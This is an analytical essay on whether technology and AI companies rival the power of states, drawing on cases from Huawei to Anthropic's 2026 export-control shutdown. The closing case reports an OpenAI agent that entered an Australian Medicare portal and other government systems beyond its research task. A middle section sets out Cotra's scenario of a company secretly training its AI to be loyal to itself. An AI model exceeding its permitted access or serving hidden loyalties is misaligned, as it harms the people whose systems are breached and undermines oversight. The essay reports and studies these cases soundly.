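Stephen Walt, an international relations scholar at Harvard, answered Bremmer in Foreign Policy the following month. In passages reproduced in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), he argues that companies operate under rules that governments make and enforce. Governments grant them limited liability and legal personality, and American law shields them from most liability for what users post. States also control the legitimate use of force, and in an emergency people turn to their government rather than to Apple's chief executive. A US government decision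 suddenly left Huawei unable to buy the chips it needed.

In 2022, Daniel Drezner, a professor at Tufts University, drew on a year's news to argue in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing* that governments still constrain technology companies. He points to the Chinese government's intervention to stop the sale of TikTok's algorithm to an American buyer, and to new US limits on chip exports that hurt Apple and Intel. Musk, who had just bought Twitter, had promised to follow the EU's new law on online platforms. Drezner responds to the common Marxist claim that the state depends on capital by arguing that capital also depends on the state, and that companies adapt when governments change course.

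These are good objections to the idea that companies are replacing states in general, but they offer much less reassurance to any particular state, because the governments in the examples are the United States, China and the European Union, which have large markets or control over key technology. Huawei's difficulties show that a strong state can cripple another country's company, but not that a small state could.

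### China's campaign against its technology companies, 2020–2023

China's campaign against its technology companies is the clearest victory for a state. It began in November 2020, when the authorities halted the flotation of Ant Group, Jack Ma's financial company. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba, Ma's online retailer, 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market position. That July they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi, days after it had sold shares in New York against their wishes. Didi left the New York exchange the next year and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and a fine of nearly $1 billion on Ant that July marked the end of the campaign.

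None of these companies could resist the Chinese government for long. Alibaba and Didi both had parent companies in the Cayman Islands, which made it easier to raise money abroad. Under the rule in *Barcelona Traction*, incorporation there would matter for an international claim, but it gave them no practical protection because their users, staff and licences were in China. The government also faced no independent court or free press that could constrain it.

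The state won, but its victory wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of Chinese technology shares. By 2022, with growth slowing, officials were promising to support the same companies. The state needed them for jobs and for its rivalry with the United States, so they still had some influence over policy, though not enough to defy a direct order.

Bremmer later accepted that China had brought its technology sector under control. In GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, a 2025 summary of his second Foreign Affairs essay, he describes China and the United States as two centres of power. China's companies serve the Communist Party, while in the United States a few companies and their owners increasingly shape the government. He sees most other countries as caught between the two.

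### Brazil's blocking of X, 2024

Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered the American company X, formerly Twitter, to block accounts that he said were spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. In April 2024 X's owner, Elon Musk, called the orders censorship and threatened to ignore them. X closed its Brazilian office in August after Moraes threatened to arrest its legal representative. Brazilian law requires companies like X to have a representative in the country, and when X failed to name a new one, Moraes issued an order on 30 August for internet providers to block the network. A five-judge panel upheld the order unanimously.

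Moraes also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Musk's SpaceX, to secure payment of X's fines. This was the most disputed part of his approach, since he treated X and SpaceX as a single economic group although they were separate companies with different shareholders. Starlink told the telecoms regulator that it would not block X until its funds were released, but agreed to comply two days later.

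After holding out for about three weeks, X blocked the accounts, appointed a representative and paid fines of 28.6 million reais (about $5.2 million), and Moraes let it return on 8 October. Both sides had claimed to be defending Brazilian users, so an outsider could not have used Eichensehr's triangle to decide who ought to give way. X gave way because it needed Brazil more than Brazil needed it. The country had more than 200 million people and roughly 20 million X users, many of whom moved to rival networks such as Bluesky.

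GZERO Media lists Brazil among the countries that cracked down on platforms without changing "who writes the rules of the digital world". Brazil did not change the rules X applies worldwide, but the company ended up following the court's rules inside the country.

A small state can also block a website, as Nauru did with Facebook from 2015 to 2018. But losing such a small market gives a company almost no reason to change its conduct. A small state's authority over its territory therefore lets it keep a service out, but gives it little power to set the terms of entry.

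Brazil's victory also depended on the United States, X's home state, staying out of the dispute. In July 2025 the next US administration put Moraes under financial sanctions, accusing him of censorship among other abuses, and imposed heavy tariffs on Brazilian goods, partly over his orders to American platforms. It lifted the sanctions on him that December. Brazil was large enough to withstand this pressure, but a smaller country might have given in to X.

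### Starlink in Ukraine, 2022–2023

Ukraine depended on Starlink and had no comparable substitute for it. On the day Russia invaded, hackers disabled thousands of modems on Viasat, a satellite network that Ukraine's military used. Two days later a Ukrainian minister asked Musk on Twitter for help, and Musk switched on Starlink within hours. By October 2022 about 20,000 terminals were keeping soldiers, hospitals and officials online. Foreign governments and other donors had fully or partly paid for most of them.

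In September 2022 Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with sea drones guided through Starlink. Musk refused to extend coverage there because he feared the attack would escalate the war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, then corrected this in 2023, saying it had never been on. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered engineers to cut coverage around Kherson, in southern Ukraine, during a Ukrainian advance in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

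Bremmer saw this as an example of technopolarity. According to GZERO Media, "even the Pentagon" could not change Musk's mind about Crimea. Musk, however, said in 2023 that American sanctions on Crimea had prevented him from providing coverage there, and that he would have obeyed an order from the US president but never received one. If so, the US government could have overruled him but did not try. On either account, people in the United States made the decision about Ukraine's operation in what international law regards as Ukrainian territory. Ukraine had no legal right to the coverage.

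Musk was constrained too. In October 2022 he said that SpaceX could not keep paying for Starlink in Ukraine indefinitely, then changed his mind the next day after public criticism. In June 2023 the US Defense Department announced a contract with SpaceX for the service. According to Isaacson, the company had by then agreed to let the US military control how Ukraine used some of the equipment.

Although Ukraine had about 40 million people before the war, far more than Denmark, it was in no position to threaten SpaceX with the loss of its market, as Brazil had threatened X, because switching Starlink off would have hurt Ukraine's own army most. Bradford (2026), in *How technology is reshaping the world order*, observes that technology companies pursue their own profits but have also become central assets for governments. A contract between a company and its home government can therefore limit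 the owner's discretion while giving that government more control over a service on which another state depends. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while they pressed Ukraine for a deal on its minerals. Musk said the report was false.

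## How dependent states are on a few AI companies, 2023–2026

Starlink's owner had influence over Ukraine's operations because the army could not replace the service in time. The case against sovereign equality assumes that AI companies can put many governments in a similar position. That would require few suppliers and no substitute that a state could start using before losing the service did serious harm. Supply is very concentrated. There is less evidence on how quickly a state could find a substitute, which depends on which layer of AI infrastructure it loses.

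### Where the computing power is

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), but the United States and China control most of the infrastructure. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts 90% of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier AI in those two countries. The figure comes from CNAS's Sovereign AI Index, a database of government-backed AI projects published in April 2026 and updated in August.

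CNAS took this figure from older work by Epoch AI, a research group that had collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the United States about 75% of their total performance and China 15%. But Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* estimates that the dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's total in March 2025, and Epoch has since retired it. The Federal Reserve (2026), which drew on Epoch's data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because China reveals little about its computing.

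In October 2026 Epoch AI published estimates based on customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data, gives the American share for the first half of 2026 as 78%. It adds that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

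Smuggling makes China's share especially uncertain. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. On the newer method, the United States and China together have a little over 80% of the world's AI computing power, but the United States has about seven times as much as China, so calling them "two AI superpowers" is misleading as a description of their hardware.

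National shares also don't show whether a state is home to the suppliers or hosts their work. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data centre capacity, and records separately where suppliers have their headquarters and where the work takes place. Companies based in Switzerland supply nine elements, but the work for only one takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies supply one element, while the work for four takes place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov point out that neither being home to a supplier nor hosting its work is enough to give a government control.

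### Chips and data centres

Five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) design the chips behind the large majority of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Huawei is the only one based outside the United States, and Epoch expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Its share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

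A chip designer can refuse to sell to a state or fill its orders last. The effect would be gradual, because chips the state has already installed would keep working. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* show that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months. A state that lost its supplier for 18 months would return to a market selling about four times as much computing power as when it left.

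The US government holds most of the power to refuse chip sales, through its export controls. Nvidia and AMD designed weaker chips for China to comply with those controls, so chip companies often carry out a policy they would rather not have. The United States is also exposed to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors because it relies on factories in Taiwan, though Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed.

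Data centres are nearly as concentrated. Epoch counted more than 60 very large AI sites in operation or under construction in July 2026, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100 equivalents (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Only three of the top 60 were in China. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The United States has 5,427 data centres of all kinds, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford's AI Index for 2026, as reported by MeriTalk.

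A company that runs a data centre abroad can turn it off or give its capacity to other customers. The host state, in turn, can inspect the building, tax it, cut its electricity or seize it. But seizure may achieve little if the operator's engineers and software are in another country. Most states have no large AI data centre on their territory to seize.

### Cloud services, models and access

Governments that cannot buy enough chips usually rent them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *AI Chip Owners* explains that Epoch divides chip makers' sales among buyers using company disclosures, press reports and analysts' estimates, then runs simulations to allow for uncertainty. The estimate counts chips by owner, wherever they are, and leaves out smuggled ones. It overstates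 how much computing power these companies rent out, because Meta has no cloud business and Google uses much of its capacity for search and advertising. The ordinary cloud market, which also stores government records, is similarly concentrated. CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300* cites research showing that Amazon, Microsoft and Google own more than half the capacity of the largest data centres.

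A cloud provider can at once stop everything a customer runs on its machines, or raise the price when moving elsewhere would take months. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, add the less visible power of surveillance, drawing on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed that whoever controls the hub of a network can watch the traffic as well as block it.

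The 50 top-ranked AI models all come from the United States and China, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and they expect single runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Very few governments could keep up. But developers compete closely. The Stanford index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, and several American companies sell models of similar quality. A ministry that has a dispute with one developer can usually switch to another, though it must rewrite and retest its software.

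OpenAI and Anthropic in turn depend on companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, from which they rent most of their computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most resources probably had access to less than half the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. So the company a government knows by name may not have the most control over the service.

Most states use frontier models through a company's website or programming interface, which is the kind of access a supplier can change fastest. The developer decides which customers may use which model, at what price and for what purposes, and can keep its best model for itself. It can change these terms in minutes, and its home government can force it to, as the United States did with Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that access can return to some countries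 before others, which gives whoever controls it bargaining power.

These figures measure the concentration of supply, but not how many hospitals, tax offices or armies would stop working without a particular supplier, which matters more to premise 3 of the argument. A government that uses a model to draft letters depends on the model's developer far less than one that uses the same model to defend its power grid.

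### How far domestic computing reduces dependence

By mid-2026 CNAS had counted 184 government-backed projects to build national computing capacity, models or datasets. These projects are good evidence of dependence because they are where governments were trying hardest to avoid it. More than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects disclosed a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those had an American one. About half of these projects therefore had a known American partner, and the real share may be higher because not every project names its suppliers. Nvidia provided chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

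CNAS concludes that a national data centre only moves a state's dependence on American technology from one layer to another. This is true, but the move gives the state more time. If it owns its chips and stores a model on them, it will lose capability over several years, whereas it can lose a rented model in an afternoon.

How much independence a state gains from AI infrastructure depends on who runs it. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion "sovereign AI cloud" has more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips inside the emirate, but the American company Oracle operates the service. The data stays in the emirate, though the power to interrupt the service may lie abroad. In South Korea, a group led by SK Telecom bought its own Nvidia chips and used up to 1,536 of them for about 73 days to train A.X K1, a Korean-language model. The group then published the model for anyone to use, so South Korea would keep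 it even if Nvidia refused to sell the country more chips.

### Open-weight models as a hedge

A.X K1 is an open-weight model, which means its developer has published the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone with enough computing power can download, adapt and run such a model without the developer's permission. For most states, this is the only realistic way to have a capable model of their own.

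The best open-weight models are now close behind the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the general gap had been about four months since January 2026, slightly wider than in October 2025. In cyber security, where falling behind is most dangerous for governments, Epoch found a gap of six to seven months in October 2026. A government that lost access to every foreign AI service could therefore still have open-weight models roughly as capable as the leading models from earlier that year.

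A lag of a few months can matter in cyber security. In July 2026 British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with the leading closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that one test used 41 recent flaws in V8, a widely used piece of browser software. The best closed models took full control in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. Another test required the models to break into a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them than these results suggest.

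Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running an open-weight model would still cost a government tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for domestic machines to serve its ministries and essential infrastructure, a few million to adapt the model to the country's language, and tens of millions a year for people who can test and operate it. A medium-sized country could afford this, but many of the smallest could not unless they shared the cost.

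The hedge also depends on companies continuing to publish their models. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) found that three-fifths of the foreign models governments had used to build their own were American, with Meta's Llama the most common. Chinese models, which were rarely used before 2025, now support projects in six countries. The American or Chinese government could stop its companies from releasing the next generation of models. In July 2026 there were reports that the United States was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and technology companies including Microsoft and Nvidia publicly defended open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to keep copies of the models they may lawfully download, along with the machines to run them, instead of relying on a website that might disappear.

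Some governments prefer to train a model from scratch. Most of these models are small, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. They can still be useful. Officials in the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a national model, to translate confidential documents, which it does better than one of Meta's models. Better training methods also halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months. A determined state can therefore build something like last year's frontier model, though that may not be enough to defend against an attacker using a current one.

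On this evidence, open-weight models make it much less plausible that a company could leave a prepared state without AI. They protect an unprepared state less, because a government that has built its services around one company's model and has no computers of its own cannot install a replacement on the day it loses access.

### Why company-to-country comparisons mislead

Comparing a company's market value with a country's gross domestic product (GDP) is like comparing the price of one person's house with another person's salary, because market value is a stock, measured at one moment, and GDP is a yearly flow. Many accounts of corporate power nevertheless skip the evidence above and compare a company's size with a country's. Singh and Reuel (2025), for instance, observe in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that the valuations of Google, Amazon and OpenAI exceed the GDP of many small countries.

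Comparing a company's annual sales with a country's GDP is better than using the company's market value, but it still overstates the company's size. GDP counts only value added, which is sales minus what a business buys from others. Nvidia was the first company worth $5 trillion (Atlantic Council, 2026), and Germany's GDP in 2025 was about the same amount. Nvidia's sales in the financial year that ended in January 2026 were about $216 billion. Most of the roughly $60 billion it spent making its products went to suppliers.

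| Measure of Nvidia | Approximate amount | Compared with Germany's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | $5 trillion | 100% |
| Annual sales | $216 billion | 4% |
| Annual value added | $150 billion | 3% |

Nvidia's value added, the measure comparable to GDP, is about 3% of Germany's GDP. The German state collects about two-fifths of GDP in taxes and social contributions, roughly nine times Nvidia's total sales.

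The correction is even larger for companies that rent their computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch. Most of that money counts towards its suppliers' value added, not its own.

In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expect the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP. This compares annual spending with annual output, but it too is better evidence of the size of the boom than of power over states.

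Some companies are larger than some countries even when a company's value added is compared with a country's GDP. Nvidia's value added is more than four times the GDP of Papua New Guinea, which launched its first national AI project in 2026. But a company's power over a state depends on what it supplies and how long the state would take to replace that supply. A large supermarket chain's value added would also exceed Papua New Guinea's GDP, but the chain could not stop the country's ministries from working.

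### What companies lack and what they have

Unlike the East India Company, AI companies have no army, no power to tax and no territory, and their home state can order them to stop at short notice.

AI companies' finances are also less secure than a government's. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the frontier developers as commercially fragile because they borrow and spend far ahead of what they earn. Anthropic had to raise $65 billion from investors in a single round in May 2026. Companies need foreign customers' money, which limits what they can threaten. But their fragility also endangers those customers, because a developer that ran out of cash might close a service or sell itself to a new owner with different terms, and a dependent state would have no say in either.

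The leading AI companies have abilities, staff and knowledge that almost no government has. They can train a frontier model and decide what it will refuse to do. They employ the researchers who know how to do this, and they can change a service in every country on the same day. They also know what their unreleased models can do, which governments learn only if the companies tell them or the law requires disclosure. Governments and universities once had most of the large computers, but companies' share of computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

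Singh and Reuel offer a more useful way to think about this than a ranking by size. They define power as the ability of a state or an AI company to influence, constrain or enable what the other does, and they sort its effects into four kinds:

- A company can weaken a state, for example by refusing to obey its rules or threatening to move elsewhere.
- A state can weaken a company through fines, antitrust cases or control of its chips and electricity.
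- A company can strengthen a state by supplying surveillance tools or military technology, or by making public services work better.
- A state can strengthen a company with subsidies, research funding or protection from competition law.

All four can happen at once between the same pair. Srivastava and Bullock (2024) reach a similar view in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*. They expect governments to keep seeking control over AI systems while relying on those same systems, mostly private, to govern, and they do not expect companies to replace states.

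The framework works less well for a dependent state. Singh and Reuel took their cases from the United States, the European Union, China and Russia, a focus on great powers that they acknowledge as a limitation. Most of the tools they list for weakening a company require a large market, a chip industry or a data centre to cut off. They also treat "the state" as one party, but a dependent state faces a company and that company's home state together. When the United States subsidises an American developer or protects it from foreign regulators, it strengthens both the company and itself, and weakens the bargaining position of every government that buys from the company. Such a case falls under two of the four headings, depending on whose power one considers.

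### A forecast that one company could overpower nations

Everything so far concerns the power to withhold a service. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argued that a company might come to have much more power than that.

As AI becomes able to find software flaws, commit fraud, spread propaganda and guide weapons, people will need AI to defend themselves against it. No single company benefits much from this now, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are within a few months of one another and customers can choose between them. But if AI takes over most of the work of improving AI, and progress becomes many times faster, a lead of a few months would equal what used to be years of progress. The leading company's system might then be so far ahead that no government agency or rival system could guard against it. In Cotra's example, people would have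 to rely on Claude, Anthropic's model, to protect them from Claude.

She sees two ways such a company could threaten even the United States. It could secretly train its system to be loyal to the company or its chief executive, then sell it to the police and the armed forces. Or it could keep the system to itself and use it to develop advanced weapons.

The argument depends mainly on how fast AI progress accelerates, and Cotra herself says the speed of this "takeoff" heavily affects the outcome. If AI speeds up research only moderately, or if chips and slow experiments limit progress, rivals will stay close enough to check the leader. Her scenario also assumes that the leader keeps its advantage through the critical months, that nobody steals or copies the system, and that the company controls its own AI. She does not take the last of these for granted.

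A reader of her essay, who writes as Linch, objected that governments are much more likely to nationalise AI companies, wholly or in part, than to be overpowered by them. The home state could send officials to a company's offices and order the cloud companies that rent it computing power to stop. A developer that owned its machines, as Google does, would be harder to stop this way, but it would still need electricity and new chips. A company that designed weapons would also need factories to make them. These objections are strong as long as the government notices in time, which is less certain if the company keeps its best system secret.

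Nationalisation would answer Cotra's question only for the United States, because other countries would still face a system under foreign control. Small states would also be at risk well before her scenario was complete, because a system could outmatch their armed forces without being able to outmatch America's.

Cotra proposes two rules, and an independent body to check that companies follow them. Companies would have to let anyone buy every model they use internally, and train their models to obey the law instead of the company. The first rule would help a dependent state only if "anyone" included foreign governments, which export controls could prevent. The second leaves open whose law a model should obey when the law of the state using it conflicts with that of the company's home state.

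## Four cases of cut-off and intrusion, 2025–2026

Market share figures indicate which companies could interrupt a government's services, but four disputes from 2025 and 2026 are better evidence of who would make that decision and what the government could do about it. The disputes involved Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, so the home state in every case was the United States.

### The International Criminal Court prosecutor's email, 2025

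In November 2024 judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences, issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and others over the war in Gaza. Neither Israel nor the United States belongs to the court. On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an order authorising sanctions on people who help the court pursue Americans or citizens of certain allies. The first person sanctioned was the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. The order relied on a 1977 law that lets a president block transactions after declaring a national emergency. The sanctions barred American companies from supplying Khan with funds, goods or services. Deliberate violations carry a penalty of up to 20 years in prison.

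The court ran its email on Microsoft's systems. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, disputed part of this story in June, saying the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court since February, during a process that ended in the "disconnection of its sanctioned official". In that statement, Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had lost his account but did not specify whether the company or the court's own administrators had switched it off.

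In either version, the rest of the court kept its email and files, so claims that an American company had shut down an international court were wrong. Microsoft also had some discretion in interpreting what the sanctions required. It told the New York Times that it had since changed its policies to protect customers in such situations, and that four ICC judges whom the United States sanctioned that June had kept their accounts.

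The court had few remedies. Its founding treaty gives it legal personality, but the United States never joined that treaty, and only states can sue at the International Court of Justice. In July 2025 a federal court in Maine stopped the government from enforcing the order against two American human rights advocates who had worked with the prosecutor's office, because the order probably violated their freedom of speech. Khan, a British citizen working in The Hague, could not rely on the same right.

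The European Union has a "blocking statute" that forbids companies in the EU to obey certain foreign sanctions. One of the sanctioned judges, Nicolas Guillou, asked the EU to use it. Using it might have put Microsoft's European subsidiaries under both an American law against serving him and a European law against refusing to. The court chose a more practical remedy and confirmed in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft's office software with a German product.

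### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, 2026

Anthropic had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million, and the armed forces used its Claude models on their classified networks. The relationship broke down after the company refused to allow the models to be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

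In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of its AI model, Claude. He threatened either to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, or to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that it was a danger to it.

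When the deadline passed on 27 February, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth announced the designation. The formal letter followed in early March, which explains why Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* dates the designation to February and Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026) dates it to March.

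Trump gave the departments that relied most on Claude up to six months to replace it. The Wall Street Journal reported that American commanders were still using it in strikes on Iran hours after his order. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that same night, but even with a rival supplier ready, the Pentagon could not change models immediately.

Anthropic could sue its own government in domestic courts. It filed two suits in different courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different statutes. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the president's order and one version of the label, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other version while it considered the case. At that stage Anthropic could work for civilian agencies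 again but remained shut out of defence contracts.

Anthropic had therefore refused its home government's terms and stayed in business. But this was a dispute between a seller and a customer, and the government never carried out its threat to compel supply. Other countries gained little from Anthropic's refusal. Amodei objected to mass surveillance at home but supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so the company's limits would not have protected a foreign ministry whose messages the United States wanted to analyse.

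### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Three months after Anthropic sued, the US government used a much stronger power against it. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on public sale for three days. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could have access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

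Anthropic could not practically separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everybody. Its other models kept working. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood the concern to be a reported way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. It replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

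Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the US government never published the letter, though an official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent it. Officials call this kind of document an "is-informed" letter because it privately informs one company that it needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but none had been this broad.

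*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the letter's two legal grounds and doubts both. The first was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Nor had it treated remote use of a program as an export, and it had taken the opposite view in published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to grant that authority, which suggests that the department did not already have it. The second ground was a rule on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that this fear had some factual basis but finds no precedent for using the rule against every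 foreigner.

The directive treated allies the same as rivals. A British official faced the same terms as a Russian one, even though Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners", but for Mythos 5 only. Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Foreign governments had to wait until 30 June, when, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, the department ended the directive.

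The shutdown lasted 18 days and probably did little practical harm abroad, because the model had launched only three days before it began and hardly any ministry could have come to rely on it. The same letter sent a year after launch would have been far more disruptive.

A foreign government had no obvious way to challenge the order. The only lawsuit Mayer Brown mentions came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada and argued that the department had exceeded its powers. Even that claim was hard to win, because the export control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary procedure for reviewing agency actions.

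### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal, June–November 2026

One week after the shutdown, on 19 June Australian time, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision. This one, an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had been told to research medical spending. It retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information.

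The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the Australian incident the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website. The Guardian reported that the agent also entered three other government systems.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching back through billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The agency's staff found the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. The Australian government therefore also caused some delay, though much less than OpenAI did.

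Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach while attending the UN General Assembly in New York. He spoke about it in his UN speech and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed, as Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and promised money for cyber defence and a local task force. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October, but Altman did not. Pearlman (2026) noted his absence in the headline *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

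The government's own inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, so officials were slow to recognise the wider importance of an incident without an attacker. The reviewers expected more such incidents, because OpenAI and Anthropic had since revealed comparable ones in other countries.

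On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans a regulator that could penalise companies for breaching safety obligations, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The legislation is due in 2027.

One recommendation is to encourage AI companies to carry out research and training in Australia, explicitly to "maximise leverage" over them. The reasoning is sound. Brazil could pressure X partly because Elon Musk's companies had staff and bank accounts there. But it is odd for a sovereign government like Australia's to have to attract more of an industry in order to regulate it.

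### The answers side by side

| | ICC prosecutor's email | Pentagon and Anthropic | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decided** | The US president imposed sanctions; Microsoft and the court worked out how to apply them | Anthropic refused two uses; the president and defence secretary retaliated | The Commerce Department; Anthropic extended the shutdown to everyone | Nobody decided on the entry; OpenAI decided when and how to disclose it |
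| **Legal basis** | Emergency economic powers | Contract terms for the refusal; procurement statutes for the label | Export control law, in a novel reading | None |
| **Notice** | Public sanctions in February; contact with Microsoft from then on | Three days | None | None; disclosure after 12 weeks |
| **Whom it affected** | Khan directly; the court's work indirectly | Anthropic, federal agencies and defence contractors | All users of both models, in every country | Services Australia and three other government systems |
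| **Remedy** | Changing supplier; limited relief for some Americans | Lawsuits, with partial success by April | Diplomacy; one customer's lawsuit | An apology, a parliamentary inquiry and new legislation |

### The June directive under the law of equals

The June directive is clearly attributable to the United States, because the Commerce Department is an organ of the state and a state is responsible for everything its organs do in that capacity. Anthropic cut off foreign users on the department's instructions, so the cut-off would also be attributable to the United States.

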